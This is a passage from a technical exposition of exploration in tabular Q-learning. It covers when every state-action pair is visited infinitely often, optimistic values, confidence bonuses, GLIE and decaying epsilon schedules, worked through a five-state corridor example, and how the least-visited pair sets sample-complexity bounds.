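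Sometimes the agent also knows how the rewards of different options are related, so trying one option gives information about others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for greedy choice to achieve sublinear regret when there are finitely many possible reward structures. In this setting, greedy choice succeeds only on problems where almost any reasonable algorithm would too.

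### In what sense infinite visits are necessary

No other algorithm could find Q* in the corridor without visiting the missing pair. Suppose going right in state 4 paid 0 instead of 1. Always going left would then be optimal, and the learned values in the table above would be correct for all nine visited pairs. An agent that never goes right in state 4 gets the same rewards and transitions in both corridors, so it cannot find the correct values for both. This supports Watkins and Dayan's view that no method could succeed in general under weaker conditions.

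Nanda and Chen mainly bound the speed of learning, but they also prove that Q-learning can fail to converge to Q* when the process itself prevents visits to some pairs. Their example has one action per state, a reward of 1 everywhere and γ = 0, so Q* is 1 in every state. If the agent cannot get from every state to every other, some group of states has no way out. An agent that starts inside this group never updates the entries for states outside it, so any of those entries that starts at a value other than 1 keeps its error forever, whatever the step sizes. Nanda and Chen conclude that their assumption, which amounts to requiring a communicating process, is the weakest possible.

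This result shows only that some starting values fail. A table that starts at 1, for example, is correct from the beginning. The starting state also matters, because an agent that starts outside the group may visit some of those states before it leaves them for good. With a step size of 1, a single visit corrects an entry, since the reward is fixed and γ is 0.

If the agent's visits do not depend on its Q-table and all step sizes are below 1, an entry's starting value keeps some positive weight after finitely many visits, so a higher starting value leads to a higher final value. For any given run of rewards and transitions, at most one starting value can then end exactly at Q*. Convergence from every starting value therefore requires infinitely many visits to every pair.

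### When neglect is harmless

An agent may not need the correct value of every pair, though. Suppose it takes at least one optimal action in each state infinitely often, and the entry for every pair it stops visiting ends at or below the true value of the best action in that state. The largest entry in each state then converges to the correct value. The targets use only this largest entry, so the entries for all pairs visited infinitely often converge to Q*.

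For example, the corridor agent that breaks ties to the right has an optimal policy even though its entries for left stay at 0, an error of 1.542. Nanda and Chen prove that the values of a greedy policy fall short of Q* by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the table. That factor is 18 when γ = 0.9, so the bound for this agent is nearly 28, although its actual shortfall is zero. An accurate table is therefore sufficient for a good policy but not necessary.

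It is hard to know which actions a learner can safely neglect. Fujimoto and colleagues show that evaluating a policy exactly requires correct transition probabilities only for the pairs that the policy uses. In a deterministic process, one recorded step per pair is enough. They also modify Q-learning so that the maximum in the target covers only actions in the record. In a deterministic process, this finds the best policy that stays within the record, as long as the record contains an action for every non-terminal state that its steps reach. In the corridor, if the record lacks the action right in state 4, that policy is to go left for ever. The method correctly computes the policy's value as 1.0 but cannot detect that the missing action would raise it to 1.602.

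### Optimistic starting values

An agent can safely decide which actions to drop if its estimates are never too low. The simplest way to arrange this is to start every entry at the highest possible value, which is 10 in the corridor. In this example, the agent is purely greedy, uses α = 0.5, and breaks ties by going left.

1. In state 0 it goes left. The target is 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, so Q(0, left) falls to 9.55.
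2. Right now has the higher entry, so the agent goes right. The target is 9, Q(0, right) falls to 9.5, and the agent is in state 1.
3. Both entries there are 10, so it goes left. The target is 0.1 + 0.9 × 9.55 ≈ 8.70, Q(1, left) falls to about 9.35, and the agent is back in state 0.
4. It goes left again, because 9.55 is more than 9.5, and Q(0, left) falls to about 9.12.
5. It then goes right twice and reaches state 2 after six steps in all.

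Each of these visits lowers the Q-value of the action the agent just took, so the untried actions look better by comparison. If its Q-values had started at zero, the same agent would have gone left forever.

In a deterministic process, if all the entries start at or above Q*, they stay there, because each update mixes an old entry with a target that is also at or above Q*. In the long run, the entries for the actions a greedy agent keeps taking satisfy the Bellman equation along its path, so they equal the return it actually gets. Since those entries are at least Q*, and no policy can achieve a higher return than Q*, the agent ends up acting optimally.

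In the corridor, this means the agent eventually always goes right. Its final entry for left in state 0 lies between the true value, 1.542, and the value of right, 1.602. If the entry were above 1.602, the agent would try left again. In state 4, where right is worth 2.442, the entry for left may stop anywhere between 1.542 and 2.442.

Optimistic starting values are not enough when outcomes are random. If the two-option agent starts both entries at 10 and uses step sizes of 1/k, the first visit to each option has a step size of 1, so it erases the starting value. The agent then drops B with probability 2/3, as before.

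### Confidence bonuses

A confidence bonus keeps the estimates high as long as bad luck could explain a low average. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) adds such a bonus to Q-learning. It considers a task divided into episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, which differs from the setting of the convergence theorem. The agent keeps a separate table for each step of the episode.

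1. Every entry starts at H, the most that an episode can pay.
2. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest entry. It never explores at random.
3. It counts the visits to the pair at that step of the episode. On the t-th visit the bonus is b_t = c√(H³ι/t), where c is a constant and ι is the logarithm of |S||A|T/p. Here |S| is the number of states, T is the total number of steps, fixed in advance, and p is the probability of failure that the user accepts.
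4. The target is the reward, plus the highest entry in the next state (capped at H), plus the bonus. The step size is (H + 1)/(H + t).

The bonus shrinks like 1/√t because the error of an average of t noisy samples does too. With probability at least 1 − p, every entry stays at or above its optimal value throughout the T steps. As long as this holds, the agent passes over a pair only when another action has a higher estimate, and it returns if that estimate later falls far enough. A few bad rewards cannot make the agent abandon the best action, because the bonus offsets them.

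The step size matters as much as the bonus. With a step size of 1/t, an entry would give equal weight to all its past targets, including early ones that the agent computed from poor estimates for later steps of the episode. The errors in those estimates could compound from step to step, growing exponentially with H. The step size (H + 1)/(H + t) puts most of the weight on roughly the latest 1/H of the visits. Errors then grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H per step, or less than 2.72 over a whole episode.

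Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret is at most a constant times √(H⁴|S||A|Tι). The √T comes from the bonuses, which add up to an amount proportional to √n over n visits to one entry. Their sum over all entries is largest when the visits are spread evenly. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero like 1/√T, apart from the logarithmic factor. A more complicated bonus, based on the observed variance, replaces H⁴ with H³ in the leading term. No algorithm can do better than the order of √(H²|S||A|T) on every problem of this kind.

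The guarantee becomes informative only after many steps. With H = 10, five states and two actions, the simpler bound is about 316√T even without the constant and the logarithm. Regret can never exceed T, so the bound is trivial until T is above 100,000. But random exploration can be far worse. Jin and colleagues recall a "combination lock", in which the agent must choose one particular action H/2 times in a row to get any reward. If the table starts at zero, epsilon-greedy Q-learning finds the sequence in a given episode with probability at most |A|^(−H/2), which is about one in a million with two actions and H = 40.

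To keep regret low, the agent gives up having every value converge. It adds a bonus only when it visits a pair, so the entry for an action it has stopped taking stays at its last estimate, which is usually too high. The table therefore can't be used to find out how bad that action is.

The probability of failure p also cannot be zero if the agent stops trying actions whose rewards are random. Suppose an agent faces options A and B from the earlier example, but B now gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, so the agent is right to drop it. If the agent drops B after finitely many tries, it does so after seeing some finite sequence of zeros and ones. The same sequence has a positive probability when B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the agent would then drop the better option for good. To be certain of acting well in the long run in both cases, the agent has to keep trying B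 forever, though it may do so less and less often.

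## Which exploration policies visit every pair infinitely often

To visit every state-action pair infinitely often, an agent must keep returning to every state and try every action infinitely often in each state it keeps returning to. An exploration rule directly controls only which actions the agent tries. Whether the agent can return to a state also depends on the decision process, which may contain states that the agent can't reach again after leaving.

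### A constant floor

In a communicating process, the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often if it always chooses each available action with probability at least some constant δ > 0. Let D be the largest number of steps on a shortest route between any two states. To visit a given pair, the agent needs at most D steps to reach the state and one more choice to take the action. It makes all these choices with probability at least δ^(D+1), wherever it starts and whatever it has learned. If transitions are random, the right choices may not lead to the intended states. Let p be the lowest probability, among the shortest routes, that they do.

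In each block of D + 1 steps, the agent therefore visits the pair with probability at least q = p δ^(D+1). It misses the pair for N blocks in a row with probability at most (1 − q)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. So the agent eventually visits the pair with probability 1, and because the same argument applies after each visit, it visits the pair infinitely often with probability 1.

In the corridor, D is 4 and p is 1. With ε = 0.1, the floor is 0.05 and q = 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. If left is the greedy action in every state, the agent takes about 3.4 million steps on average before it goes right in state 4. This average does not grow, however long the agent has been running.

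Singh and colleagues describe a family of rules that give every action a constant, positive minimum probability. The agent ranks the actions in a state by their current values and gives each rank a fixed probability, with the largest for the top rank and the minimum for the lowest. Epsilon-greedy and uniformly random choice both belong to this family. A greedy policy does not, because it gives the lowest rank a probability of zero.

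Softmax with a fixed temperature is not in the family, because its probabilities depend on the values, not just their order. Each action's probability still has a positive lower bound if the values stay bounded. In the corridor with a table that starts at 0, two entries for the same state never differ by more than 2.442, so at τ = 1 each action has a probability of at least 0.08. At τ = 0.1 the bound is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is enough for the theorem but too small to be useful in practice.

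A constant floor on exploration permanently reduces the agent's reward. With ε = 0.1, an agent that has already learned Q* in the corridor earns about 0.176 per step instead of 0.2. It also learns less and less from exploring, because the convergence theorem requires step sizes that shrink to zero. Singh and colleagues call it "somewhat self-contradictory" for an agent to keep exploring when it can no longer learn from what it finds. The argument for persistent exploration is that it lets the agent adapt if the process changes, but this also requires step sizes that do not shrink to zero.

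### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

An agent that lets its exploration fade can avoid the permanent loss, provided that the exploration does not fade so fast that it stops. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas show where the boundary lies. Take a sequence of events A₁, A₂, A₃, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …

- The finite-sum lemma: if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen.
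- The infinite-sum lemma: if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

The finite-sum lemma holds because the sum is the expected number of events that happen. If that number were infinite with positive probability, its expectation would be infinite too. This is why the agent that went right in state 0 with probability 1/t² eventually stopped going right there.

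For the infinite-sum lemma, consider the probability that none of the events from A_n to A_N happens. Since they are independent, it is

(1 − p_n)(1 − p_{n+1}) … (1 − p_N) ≤ exp(−(p_n + p_{n+1} + … + p_N)).

The right-hand side goes to zero as N grows, so another event will occur no matter how late one starts watching. If p_i = 1/i, for example, the expected number of events in the first million trials is only about 14, but events continue to occur indefinitely. The convergence proof used the same inequality to remove the starting value of a table entry.

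Without independence, an infinite sum of probabilities does not guarantee that any A_i happens. For example, if every A_i is the event that the same fair coin toss lands heads, each has probability 1/2 and the sum is infinite, but with probability 1/2 none of them happens.

An agent's choices are not independent either. Each action it takes can change its table, and the table affects the probabilities of its later actions. Singh and colleagues therefore use a conditional version of the lemma, which they take from a textbook by Leo Breiman. Let p_i now be the probability of A_i given everything that happened before it. These probabilities may differ from run to run. Apart from a set of runs with total probability 0, infinitely many of the events happen in a run exactly when the p_i for that run add up to infinity.

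The conditional lemma compares two running totals. One counts the events that have happened, and the other adds up the probability each event had just before it was decided. The totals differ only by chance, and with probability 1 either both grow without limit or both stay bounded. In the coin example, the conditional probabilities after the toss are all 1 or all 0, so the two totals grow together or stop together.

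The conditional lemma can be used to prove infinite exploration without a constant floor. Singh and colleagues assume that the process is communicating and that, in any state the agent visits infinitely often, each action's probabilities sum to infinity over those visits. The proof has four steps.

1. There are finitely many states and infinitely many steps, so the agent visits at least one state infinitely often.
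2. In such a state the probabilities of every action have an infinite sum over the visits. By the conditional lemma, the agent takes every action there infinitely often.
3. Each time it takes action a in state s, it moves to s′ with the same probability P(s′ | s, a). If this is positive, adding it up over infinitely many tries gives infinity, so the agent also visits s′ infinitely often.
4. The states that the agent visits infinitely often therefore form a set that no action can leave. In a communicating process, the only such set is the set of all states.

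### GLIE: exploration that fades with the visits to a state

Singh and colleagues call a policy GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it meets two conditions. The agent must take each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often. The policy must also, with probability 1, be greedy in the limit with respect to the current table. These conditions do not guarantee that the agent visits every state, so Singh and colleagues also assume that the process is communicating.

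With a GLIE policy in such a process, the agent visits every pair infinitely often, so Q-learning's table converges to Q* under the usual step sizes. The agent's behaviour also becomes optimal because exploration fades. If the exploration rate has a constant floor, the table still converges to Q*, but the behaviour does not become optimal.

Because Sarsa is on-policy, even its tabular form needs exploration to fade if it is to converge to Q*. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with γ = 0.9. In one of the states, action r is worth 75.8 and action l 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it explores on half of its steps, r is worth 58.6 and l 58.8, because r leads to a state where a random action can greatly reduce the return. A Sarsa agent that keeps exploring at that rate would learn to prefer l. Under a GLIE policy, exploration fades and the gap between Sarsa's target and Q-learning's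 vanishes. Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa also converges to Q* under such a policy. Orseau and Armstrong build their condition for interruptible agents on the definition of GLIE.

The paper gives two GLIE schedules. Both depend on n(s), the number of visits to the current state s so far, including the present one.

The simpler schedule is epsilon-greedy with ε = c/n(s), where c lies between 0 and 1 and n(s) is the number of visits to state s. At the i-th visit to a state, each action has probability at least c/(i|A|). The sum of 1/i is infinite, so the four-step argument applies and the agent visits every state infinitely often. As a result, n(s) goes to infinity and ε goes to zero in every state. A schedule of c/n(s)² would fail, because the sum of 1/i² is finite and the agent could abandon an action after a few bad results.

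The other schedule is softmax with a temperature that falls as the count rises. Let C(s) be the difference between the highest and the lowest entry for state s. The temperature is

τ = C(s)/ln n(s).

Softmax weights the lowest-valued action, relative to the highest-valued one, by exp(−C(s)/τ) = exp(−ln n(s)) = 1/n(s). The weights add up to at most |A| times the largest weight, so every action has probability at least 1/(|A| n(s)). The sum of these lower bounds over visits to s is also infinite. Because the values stay bounded, so does C(s), and the temperature τ = C(s)/ln n(s) goes to zero as n(s) grows. The probability of any action whose value stays below the best by a fixed margin therefore goes to zero.

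With two actions, the values cancel and the worse action has probability 1/(n(s) + 1), so in the corridor this softmax rule is almost the same as epsilon-greedy with c/n(s). With more actions, the probabilities of the non-greedy actions also depend on their values. An action whose value lies halfway between the best and the worst has a weight of 1/√n(s) relative to the best, so the agent tries it far more often than the worst one.

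The division by C(s) is essential. If the temperature were just 1/ln n(s), an action that looks worse than the best by a margin g would have a weight of n(s)^(−g), and the sum of these weights is finite if g is greater than 1. This can happen in the corridor if all the rewards are doubled. An agent that has always gone left in state 0 would then have an entry near 2 for left and 0 for right, and with positive probability it would never go right again.

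### Exploration that fades with the clock

Many practitioners let ε depend on the total number of steps t instead of on the visits to each state, which is simpler because the agent doesn't have to count visits. But the second step of the argument above can then fail. Suppose a rarely visited state receives its second visit at step 1,000 and its third at step 1,000,000. On the third visit, the agent explores with probability c/3 if ε = c/n(s), but with probability only c/1,000,000 if ε = c/t.

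The corridor shows how exploration can fail when the agent starts in state 0 with the misleading table from the previous section. Left stays greedy in every state until the agent goes right in state 4, which requires picking right by exploration five times in a row. If ε barely changes over those five steps, the probability of picking right each time is about (ε/2)⁵.

With ε = t^(−β), this is t^(−5β)/32. If β is at most 1/5, the sum over all t is infinite, and the agent is certain to go right in state 4 eventually. If β is larger, the sum is finite, and there is a positive probability that the agent never does.

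The seemingly popular choice ε = 1/√t decays far faster than the limit allows. Over an endless run, the agent is expected to complete all five steps about 0.005 times, so it has roughly one chance in 200 of ever discovering the reward. It still tries both actions in state 0 infinitely often and keeps reaching state 2, because the probability of two exploratory steps in a row is proportional to 1/t. The probability of three in a row is proportional to t^(−3/2), so the agent eventually stops reaching state 3.

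#### The path-length rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for any communicating process. Divide time into blocks of k = D + 1 steps, where D is again the longest of the shortest trips between two states. If ε never increases, the agent visits a given pair during a block with probability at least p(ε/|A|)^k, where ε is the value at the end of the block. By the conditional lemma, it visits every pair infinitely often if

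ε₁^k + ε₂^k + ε₃^k + … is infinite.

For ε = t^(−β) this means β ≤ 1/k. The condition is sufficient in general, and the corridor shows that in some processes ε cannot decay any faster. A shortest trip never passes through the same state twice, so D is at most |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The schedule t^(−1/|S|) therefore ensures that every pair is visited infinitely often in any communicating process.

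Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere (2021), in *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, derive nearly the same rule for a different kind of learner. Their agent estimates the rewards and transition probabilities themselves and stops once it can identify the best policy with a chosen level of confidence. At each step t, it mixes its preferred policy with a uniformly random one, which has weight ε_t. They prove that the agent visits every pair infinitely often if ε_t decreases and is never below t^(−1/(m+1)), where m is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between states.

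Their m differs slightly from the D used here because it also includes trips of at least one step from a state back to itself. In the corridor, the trip from state 4 back to state 4 takes five steps, so m is 5 and their schedule is t^(−1/6). This is more cautious than necessary, because an agent already in state 4 can go right without making the round trip first. When m is unknown, they suggest using |S| − 1 instead. That number can be smaller than m, as it is here, but the resulting schedule, t^(−1/|S|), is the safe one found above.

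Al Marjani and colleagues also show that such slow decay is necessary in the worst case. Their example is a version of RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which the agent must move right along a chain of states to find the best reward. Two equivalent left actions return it to the start, where they give a small reward. An agent that underestimates the value of the far end may keep comparing these two actions and go right only with probability ε_t. If ε_t = t^(−α) with α above 1/(|S| − 1), the expected number of visits to the last state is a finite M, so with probability at least 1/2 the agent visits it at most 2M times.

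This leaves a gap between 1/|S|, which is safe, and 1/(|S| − 1), above which the example fails. Counting visits to pairs instead of states closes the gap. In the corridor, reaching state 4 takes four exploratory steps, and moving right from it takes a fifth. With β = 0.22, which lies between 1/5 and 1/4, an agent that always prefers left reaches state 4 infinitely often but moves right from it only finitely often. Q-learning needs infinitely many visits to every pair, so the relevant limit here is 1/5.

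#### A schedule that needs no path length

An agent usually does not know how long the paths are, but the schedule ε = c/ln t works for every length, with any positive c and ε capped at 1 for small t. This is because (ln t)ᵏ grows more slowly than t for every k. For example, (ln t)⁵ is smaller than t for all t above about 332,000. Beyond that point, the terms (c/ln t)⁵ are larger than c⁵/t. The sum of c⁵/t is infinite, so the sum of (c/ln t)⁵ is too. The same argument holds for every other k, with a different threshold for t.

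The schedule is also greedy in the limit, so it is GLIE in every communicating process. But it becomes greedy slowly, and with c = 1 the agent still takes about 4.8% of its actions at random after a billion steps and 3.6% after a trillion. A smaller c makes random actions less frequent, but in the corridor it also multiplies the rate of five-step successes by c⁵ relative to c = 1.

### How rare "infinitely often" can be

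All these guarantees apply to an endless run. The altered corridor from the previous section, in which going right in state 4 gives a reward of 0, illustrates what they mean in a finite one. With the same starting table, left always remains the greedy action, so the agent goes right in state 4 only through exploration. It must do so infinitely often to learn the true value of that pair. The table below gives the approximate expected number of times it goes right in state 4 in the first billion steps.

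| Schedule for ε | Infinitely many passes? | Expected passes in a billion steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, constant | yes | 300 |
| n(s)^(−1/5) | yes | 180 |
| 1/ln t | yes | 11 |
| n(s)^(−1/2) | yes | 1 |
| t^(−1/5) | yes | 0.6 |
| c/n(s), with c just below 1 | yes | 0.1 |
| t^(−1/2) | no | 0.005 |

The schedule t^(−1/5) is exactly at the boundary of the path-length rule, so the expected number of passes grows only like the logarithm of t, divided by 32, and reaches one after more than 10¹⁵ steps. Al Marjani and colleagues avoid the boundary in their main theorem by slowing the decay to t^(−1/(2(m+1))). With high probability, the number of visits to every pair then grows at least like t^(1/4). In the corridor, this schedule is t^(−1/12) and would give about 8,500 passes in a billion steps, but the agent would still be taking 18% of its actions at random at the end.

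GLIE's standard schedule, c/n(s), does worse than any other schedule in the table that has a guarantee. The agent spends almost all its time in state 0, so n(0) is close to t, and it goes right from state 0 with probability c/(2n(0)). After t steps it has therefore visited state 1 about (c/2) ln t times. It goes right from state 1 about (c/2) ln n(1) times, and each further state adds another logarithm. Ignoring constants, the number of passes through the last pair grows like ln ln ln ln ln t.

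This function goes to infinity, but too slowly for any physical process to reach even modest values. With c just below 1, four expected steps to the right from state 3 require about 1,700 visits to state 3. Those visits require more than 10^1,450 visits to state 2, which in turn require a number of visits to state 1 that has more than 10^1,450 digits. Any passes the agent makes in a realistic run come almost entirely from lucky early laps, when the counts are small and ε is large.

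Setting an exploration schedule based on visit counts doesn't require knowing the path length, since n(s)^(−β) works for every β up to 1. Exploration can still be extremely slow if β is close to 1, because the agent keeps exploring in the remote states but rarely leaves the familiar ones. With β = 1/5, the visit-based schedule gives 180 passes, compared with 0.6 for a clock-based schedule with the same exponent.

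Every schedule does worse on longer paths. In a corridor with ten states, 1/ln t is just as certain to succeed eventually, but the expected number of passes would reach one only after more than 10¹⁹ steps. A learner with a fixed number of steps therefore needs a bound on how often it visits each pair, not only a proof that it visits them all infinitely often.

### Processes that are easier to explore

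The path-length rule assumes the worst case, in which the agent must choose every step against its own preference. In some processes, the agent moves between states mostly by chance. Al Marjani and colleagues consider ergodic processes, in which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. They show that ε = t^(−ζ) is then enough for any ζ below 1, regardless of path length.

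This is because the agent only needs one exploratory choice at a time. If it spends at least a fraction f of its steps in a state, its i-th visit there comes by about step i/f. Under a 1/t schedule, ε at that visit is at least about f/i, and the sum of these values over all visits is infinite. The agent therefore still visits every pair infinitely often in the limiting case ζ = 1. The corridor would become ergodic if the left action sometimes slipped and moved the agent up one state. A 1/t schedule would then suffice, whereas the original corridor needs t^(−1/5).

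Singh and colleagues mention that the best backgammon program of the time had learned with a purely greedy policy. The dice produce varied positions even if a player never experiments, but they do not make the player try every move in each position, so the convergence theorem still would not apply.

Tasks that end can be easier too. Boyajian, Clausen and colleagues (2020), in *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes*, represent the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave. Formally, such a process is not communicating, but in practice, as they point out, the agent starts again from some initial state. If every episode ends and the starting state is fixed, a constant floor gives infinitely many visits to every pair that the agent can reach from that state, even if the agent could not have returned there on its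 own.

### Infinite exploration without random actions

A recent proof of the same kind shows that an agent does not need random choices at all. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Driven Exploration*, propose a version of Q-learning that gives each action in the current state a score and takes the action with the highest one. The score is

w² σ²/(N(N + 1)),

where N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in this state, w is the action's softmax weight, and σ² is the variance of its past update targets. An untried action has an infinite score. The aim is to spend each step where it most reduces the uncertainty about which action is best.

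The proof that this agent visits every pair infinitely often uses simple counting instead of the conditional lemma. The values stay between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no weight w falls below a fixed positive number. The algorithm also keeps σ² at or above a chosen minimum. While the agent neglects an action, that action's N stays the same and its score stays above some positive level. The scores of the other actions fall roughly like 1/N², so the neglected action eventually has the highest score. In the long run, each action receives at least a fixed share of the visits to its state.

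The minimum on σ² is essential here. Every outcome in the corridor is certain, so once an action's target settled, its measured variance would soon be almost zero. Without the minimum, the action's score could shrink towards zero and the agent could stop choosing it permanently.

The rest of the proof follows that of Singh and colleagues and also assumes a communicating process. Since each action keeps a fixed share, the behaviour never becomes greedy, so the method is not GLIE. Luong and colleagues accept this because they judge the agent only by the policy it returns at the end.

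The same score can also guide tree search, where a program plans by simulating many possible futures from one starting position. The analysis there does not assume a communicating process. Each simulation restarts from the same position and lasts a limited number of steps, so the program can keep sampling the futures that matter for its decision, even those that include an irreversible step.

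## How the lower bound on exploration sets the speed of learning

Infinite exploration guarantees that every table entry eventually becomes correct. The speed of learning depends largely on the state-action pair the agent visits least, because the error in that pair's entry can spread to other entries through their targets. Let μ_min be the long-run share of steps the agent spends on this pair. An exploration floor puts a lower limit on μ_min, but μ_min can be much smaller than the floor.

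### The least visited pair

Suppose an agent in the corridor goes right with the same probability p in every state. Each state then gets p times as many visits as the state before it. With p = 1/2, states 0 to 4 get 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31 of the visits. The agent takes each action on half of its visits to state 4, so μ_min is 1/62.

With epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, p is 0.05 while left looks best in every state. The least visited pair is (state 4, right), and 1/μ_min is about 3.4 million, which matches the average wait for that pair in the previous section. Once right looks best in every state, p rises to 0.95, the least visited pair becomes (state 4, left), and 1/μ_min falls to 111. The same ε can therefore explore well or very poorly, depending on the current table.

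The table below gives 1/μ_min for corridors of different lengths. These figures depend only on how the agent chooses its actions, not on the rewards.

| States | ε = 0.1, left looks best | Uniformly random actions | Best fixed policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.4 million | 62 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | about 2.1 million | 230 |

Both kinds of random exploration take time that grows exponentially with the length of the corridor. At a million steps per second, the epsilon-greedy agent in the 20-state corridor would go right in the last state about once every 3.5 trillion years.

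The best fixed policy avoids this by going right more often in the early states. In the five-state corridor, it goes right with probability 5/6 in state 0, then 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and finally 1/2. Its shares match those of the fixed 20-step sequence from the section on the convergence proof. But choosing these probabilities requires knowing the corridor's layout.

The speed of learning also depends on how quickly the agent's starting point stops affecting where it is. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, measure this by the mixing time, t_mix, which is the first step at which, from any starting pair, the probability of being in any given set of pairs is within 1/4 of its long-run value. In the corridor, t_mix is 3 under uniformly random actions and 2 under epsilon-greedy while left looks best. The epsilon-greedy agent mixes faster because it is almost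 always back in state 0, so fast mixing does not imply thorough exploration.

### Learning from one run under a fixed policy

Li, Wei and colleagues consider an agent that learns from a single run under a fixed behaviour policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that the agent's position settles to its long-run distribution from any start. With a suitable constant step size, every entry is then within ξ of Q*, with high probability, after a number of steps of the order of

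1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ξ²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)),

apart from logarithmic factors.

The factor 1/μ_min converts visits into steps. In T steps the agent visits its rarest pair about μ_min T times, so if that pair's entry needs K updates, the agent needs about K/μ_min steps. The first term is the number of steps the agent would need if each step drew a pair independently according to the long-run shares. The second is the number of extra steps needed for the visit counts to settle near those shares. It barely depends on the accuracy ξ, so it matters less as the run gets longer.

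For an accuracy of 0.03, enough to make the greedy policy optimal in the corridor, the first term is about 7 billion steps under uniformly random actions and 3.7 × 10¹⁴ under the policy that goes left 95% of the time. Q-learning needs far fewer steps in the corridor, because the corridor has no noise. By the crude argument in the section on the convergence proof, 260 visits to each pair are enough with a step size of 0.5. At the long-run visit rates, that takes about 16,000 steps under uniform actions and 880 million under the other policy. In both calculations, the policy that mostly goes left needs about 54,000 times as many steps.

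The dependence on 1/μ_min cannot generally be improved. If the agent divides its time almost equally between all pairs, 1/μ_min is close to the number of pairs, |S||A|, and in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to |S||A|. The best earlier bound contained 1/μ_min², which would add another factor of 3.4 million for the misled agent in the corridor.

In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) reduced the power of 1/(1 − γ) from five to four for learning from a single run. They also constructed a process with four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs at least on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ξ²) rounds, even when a simulator lets it update every pair in each round. A better analysis therefore can't lower the fourth power for Q-learning. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them need only the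 third power, which no method can improve on in general.

Q-learning loses this factor because its target takes the maximum of several noisy entries. An entry that is too high by chance is more likely to be the maximum, so the targets tend to be too high. Proving the fourth power takes more care than proving the fifth. Chen and colleagues' short proof for the simulator setting bounds each random error only by its largest possible size and yields the fifth power. To reach the fourth, they track the variance of the errors, which can be much smaller than that worst case.

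### How step sizes can waste the visits

Suppose the agent updates every entry in each round and there is no noise. An update with step size α keeps a fraction 1 − α of the entry's old error and adds at most αγ times the largest error. Each round therefore multiplies the bound on the largest error by 1 − α(1 − γ).

With α = 1/k in round k, the product of these factors falls like k^(−(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.9 this is k^(−0.1), so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times as many rounds. With α = 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), the product after k rounds is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), which reaches one tenth after 90 rounds for γ = 0.9. Both choices satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem.

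Csaba Szepesvári's *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997) showed how uneven visits make the first problem worse. The rate depends on R, the ratio of the least visited pair's share of visits to the most visited pair's. With step sizes of one over the number of visits, the long-run error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−R(1 − γ)) when R(1 − γ) is below 1/2. In the corridor under uniform actions, R is 1/16 and the exponent is 1/160, so halving this bound would take about 10⁴⁸ times as many steps.

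Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour (2003) obtained bounds for a finite number of steps in *Learning Rates for Q-Learning*. As Li, Wei and colleagues report, these bounds use the cover time t_cover, here the number of steps that gives the agent at least an even chance of visiting every pair from any start. With α = 1/k, the bound is

t_cover^(1/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)⁴ξ²),

so at γ = 0.9 it grows with the tenth power of the cover time. With α = 1/k^ω, where ω lies between 1/2 and 1, the exponent no longer depends on γ. The bound becomes

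(t_cover^(1 + 3ω)/((1 − γ)⁴ξ²))^(1/ω) + (t_cover/(1 − γ))^(1/(1 − ω)).

The second term becomes very large when ω is near 1, while the first term's dependence on the accuracy ξ approaches 1/ξ⁴ as ω nears 1/2. With a constant step size, Li, Wei and colleagues obtain a bound proportional to t_cover/((1 − γ)⁵ξ²), which grows only linearly with the cover time.

That constant step size has to be tiny, though. It is proportional to (1 − γ)⁴ξ²/γ², which is about 10⁻⁷ in the corridor for ξ = 0.03, and it must be even smaller if mixing is slow. Li, Wei and colleagues give an alternative that doesn't require knowing the mixing time or the desired accuracy in advance. The agent counts its visits, uses the smallest observed share as its estimate of μ_min, and revises the estimate only when that share has changed by at least a factor of three. It then lowers the step size in stages, roughly in proportion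 to (ln t)/(μ_min t). This gives a bound of the same order as before.

### Policies that change as the agent learns

As an epsilon-greedy or softmax agent updates its table, its policy changes, and so does μ_min. To avoid this difficulty, many analyses assume that every policy visits every state at some minimum rate. Nanda and Chen give a two-state example where this assumption fails. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there and gives a reward of 1, while the other moves it to the second state and gives no reward. From the second state, the agent always returns to the first. If the agent leaves the first state with probability p, it spends a share p/(1 + p) of its time in the second. As the agent learns that staying is better, p falls, and so does that share.

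Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy can connect all the states, so the process must be communicating. The agent never has to follow this policy. It serves as a yardstick for how hard the process is to explore, and it can always be chosen to give every action positive probability. Their analysis uses four quantities:

- λ = ε/|A|, the exploration floor;
- μ_b, the smallest share of time that the yardstick policy spends in any state;
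- r_b, a number of steps after which a "lazy" version of that policy could be in any state, whatever its starting state;
- δ_b, the smallest probability with which it is then in any given state.

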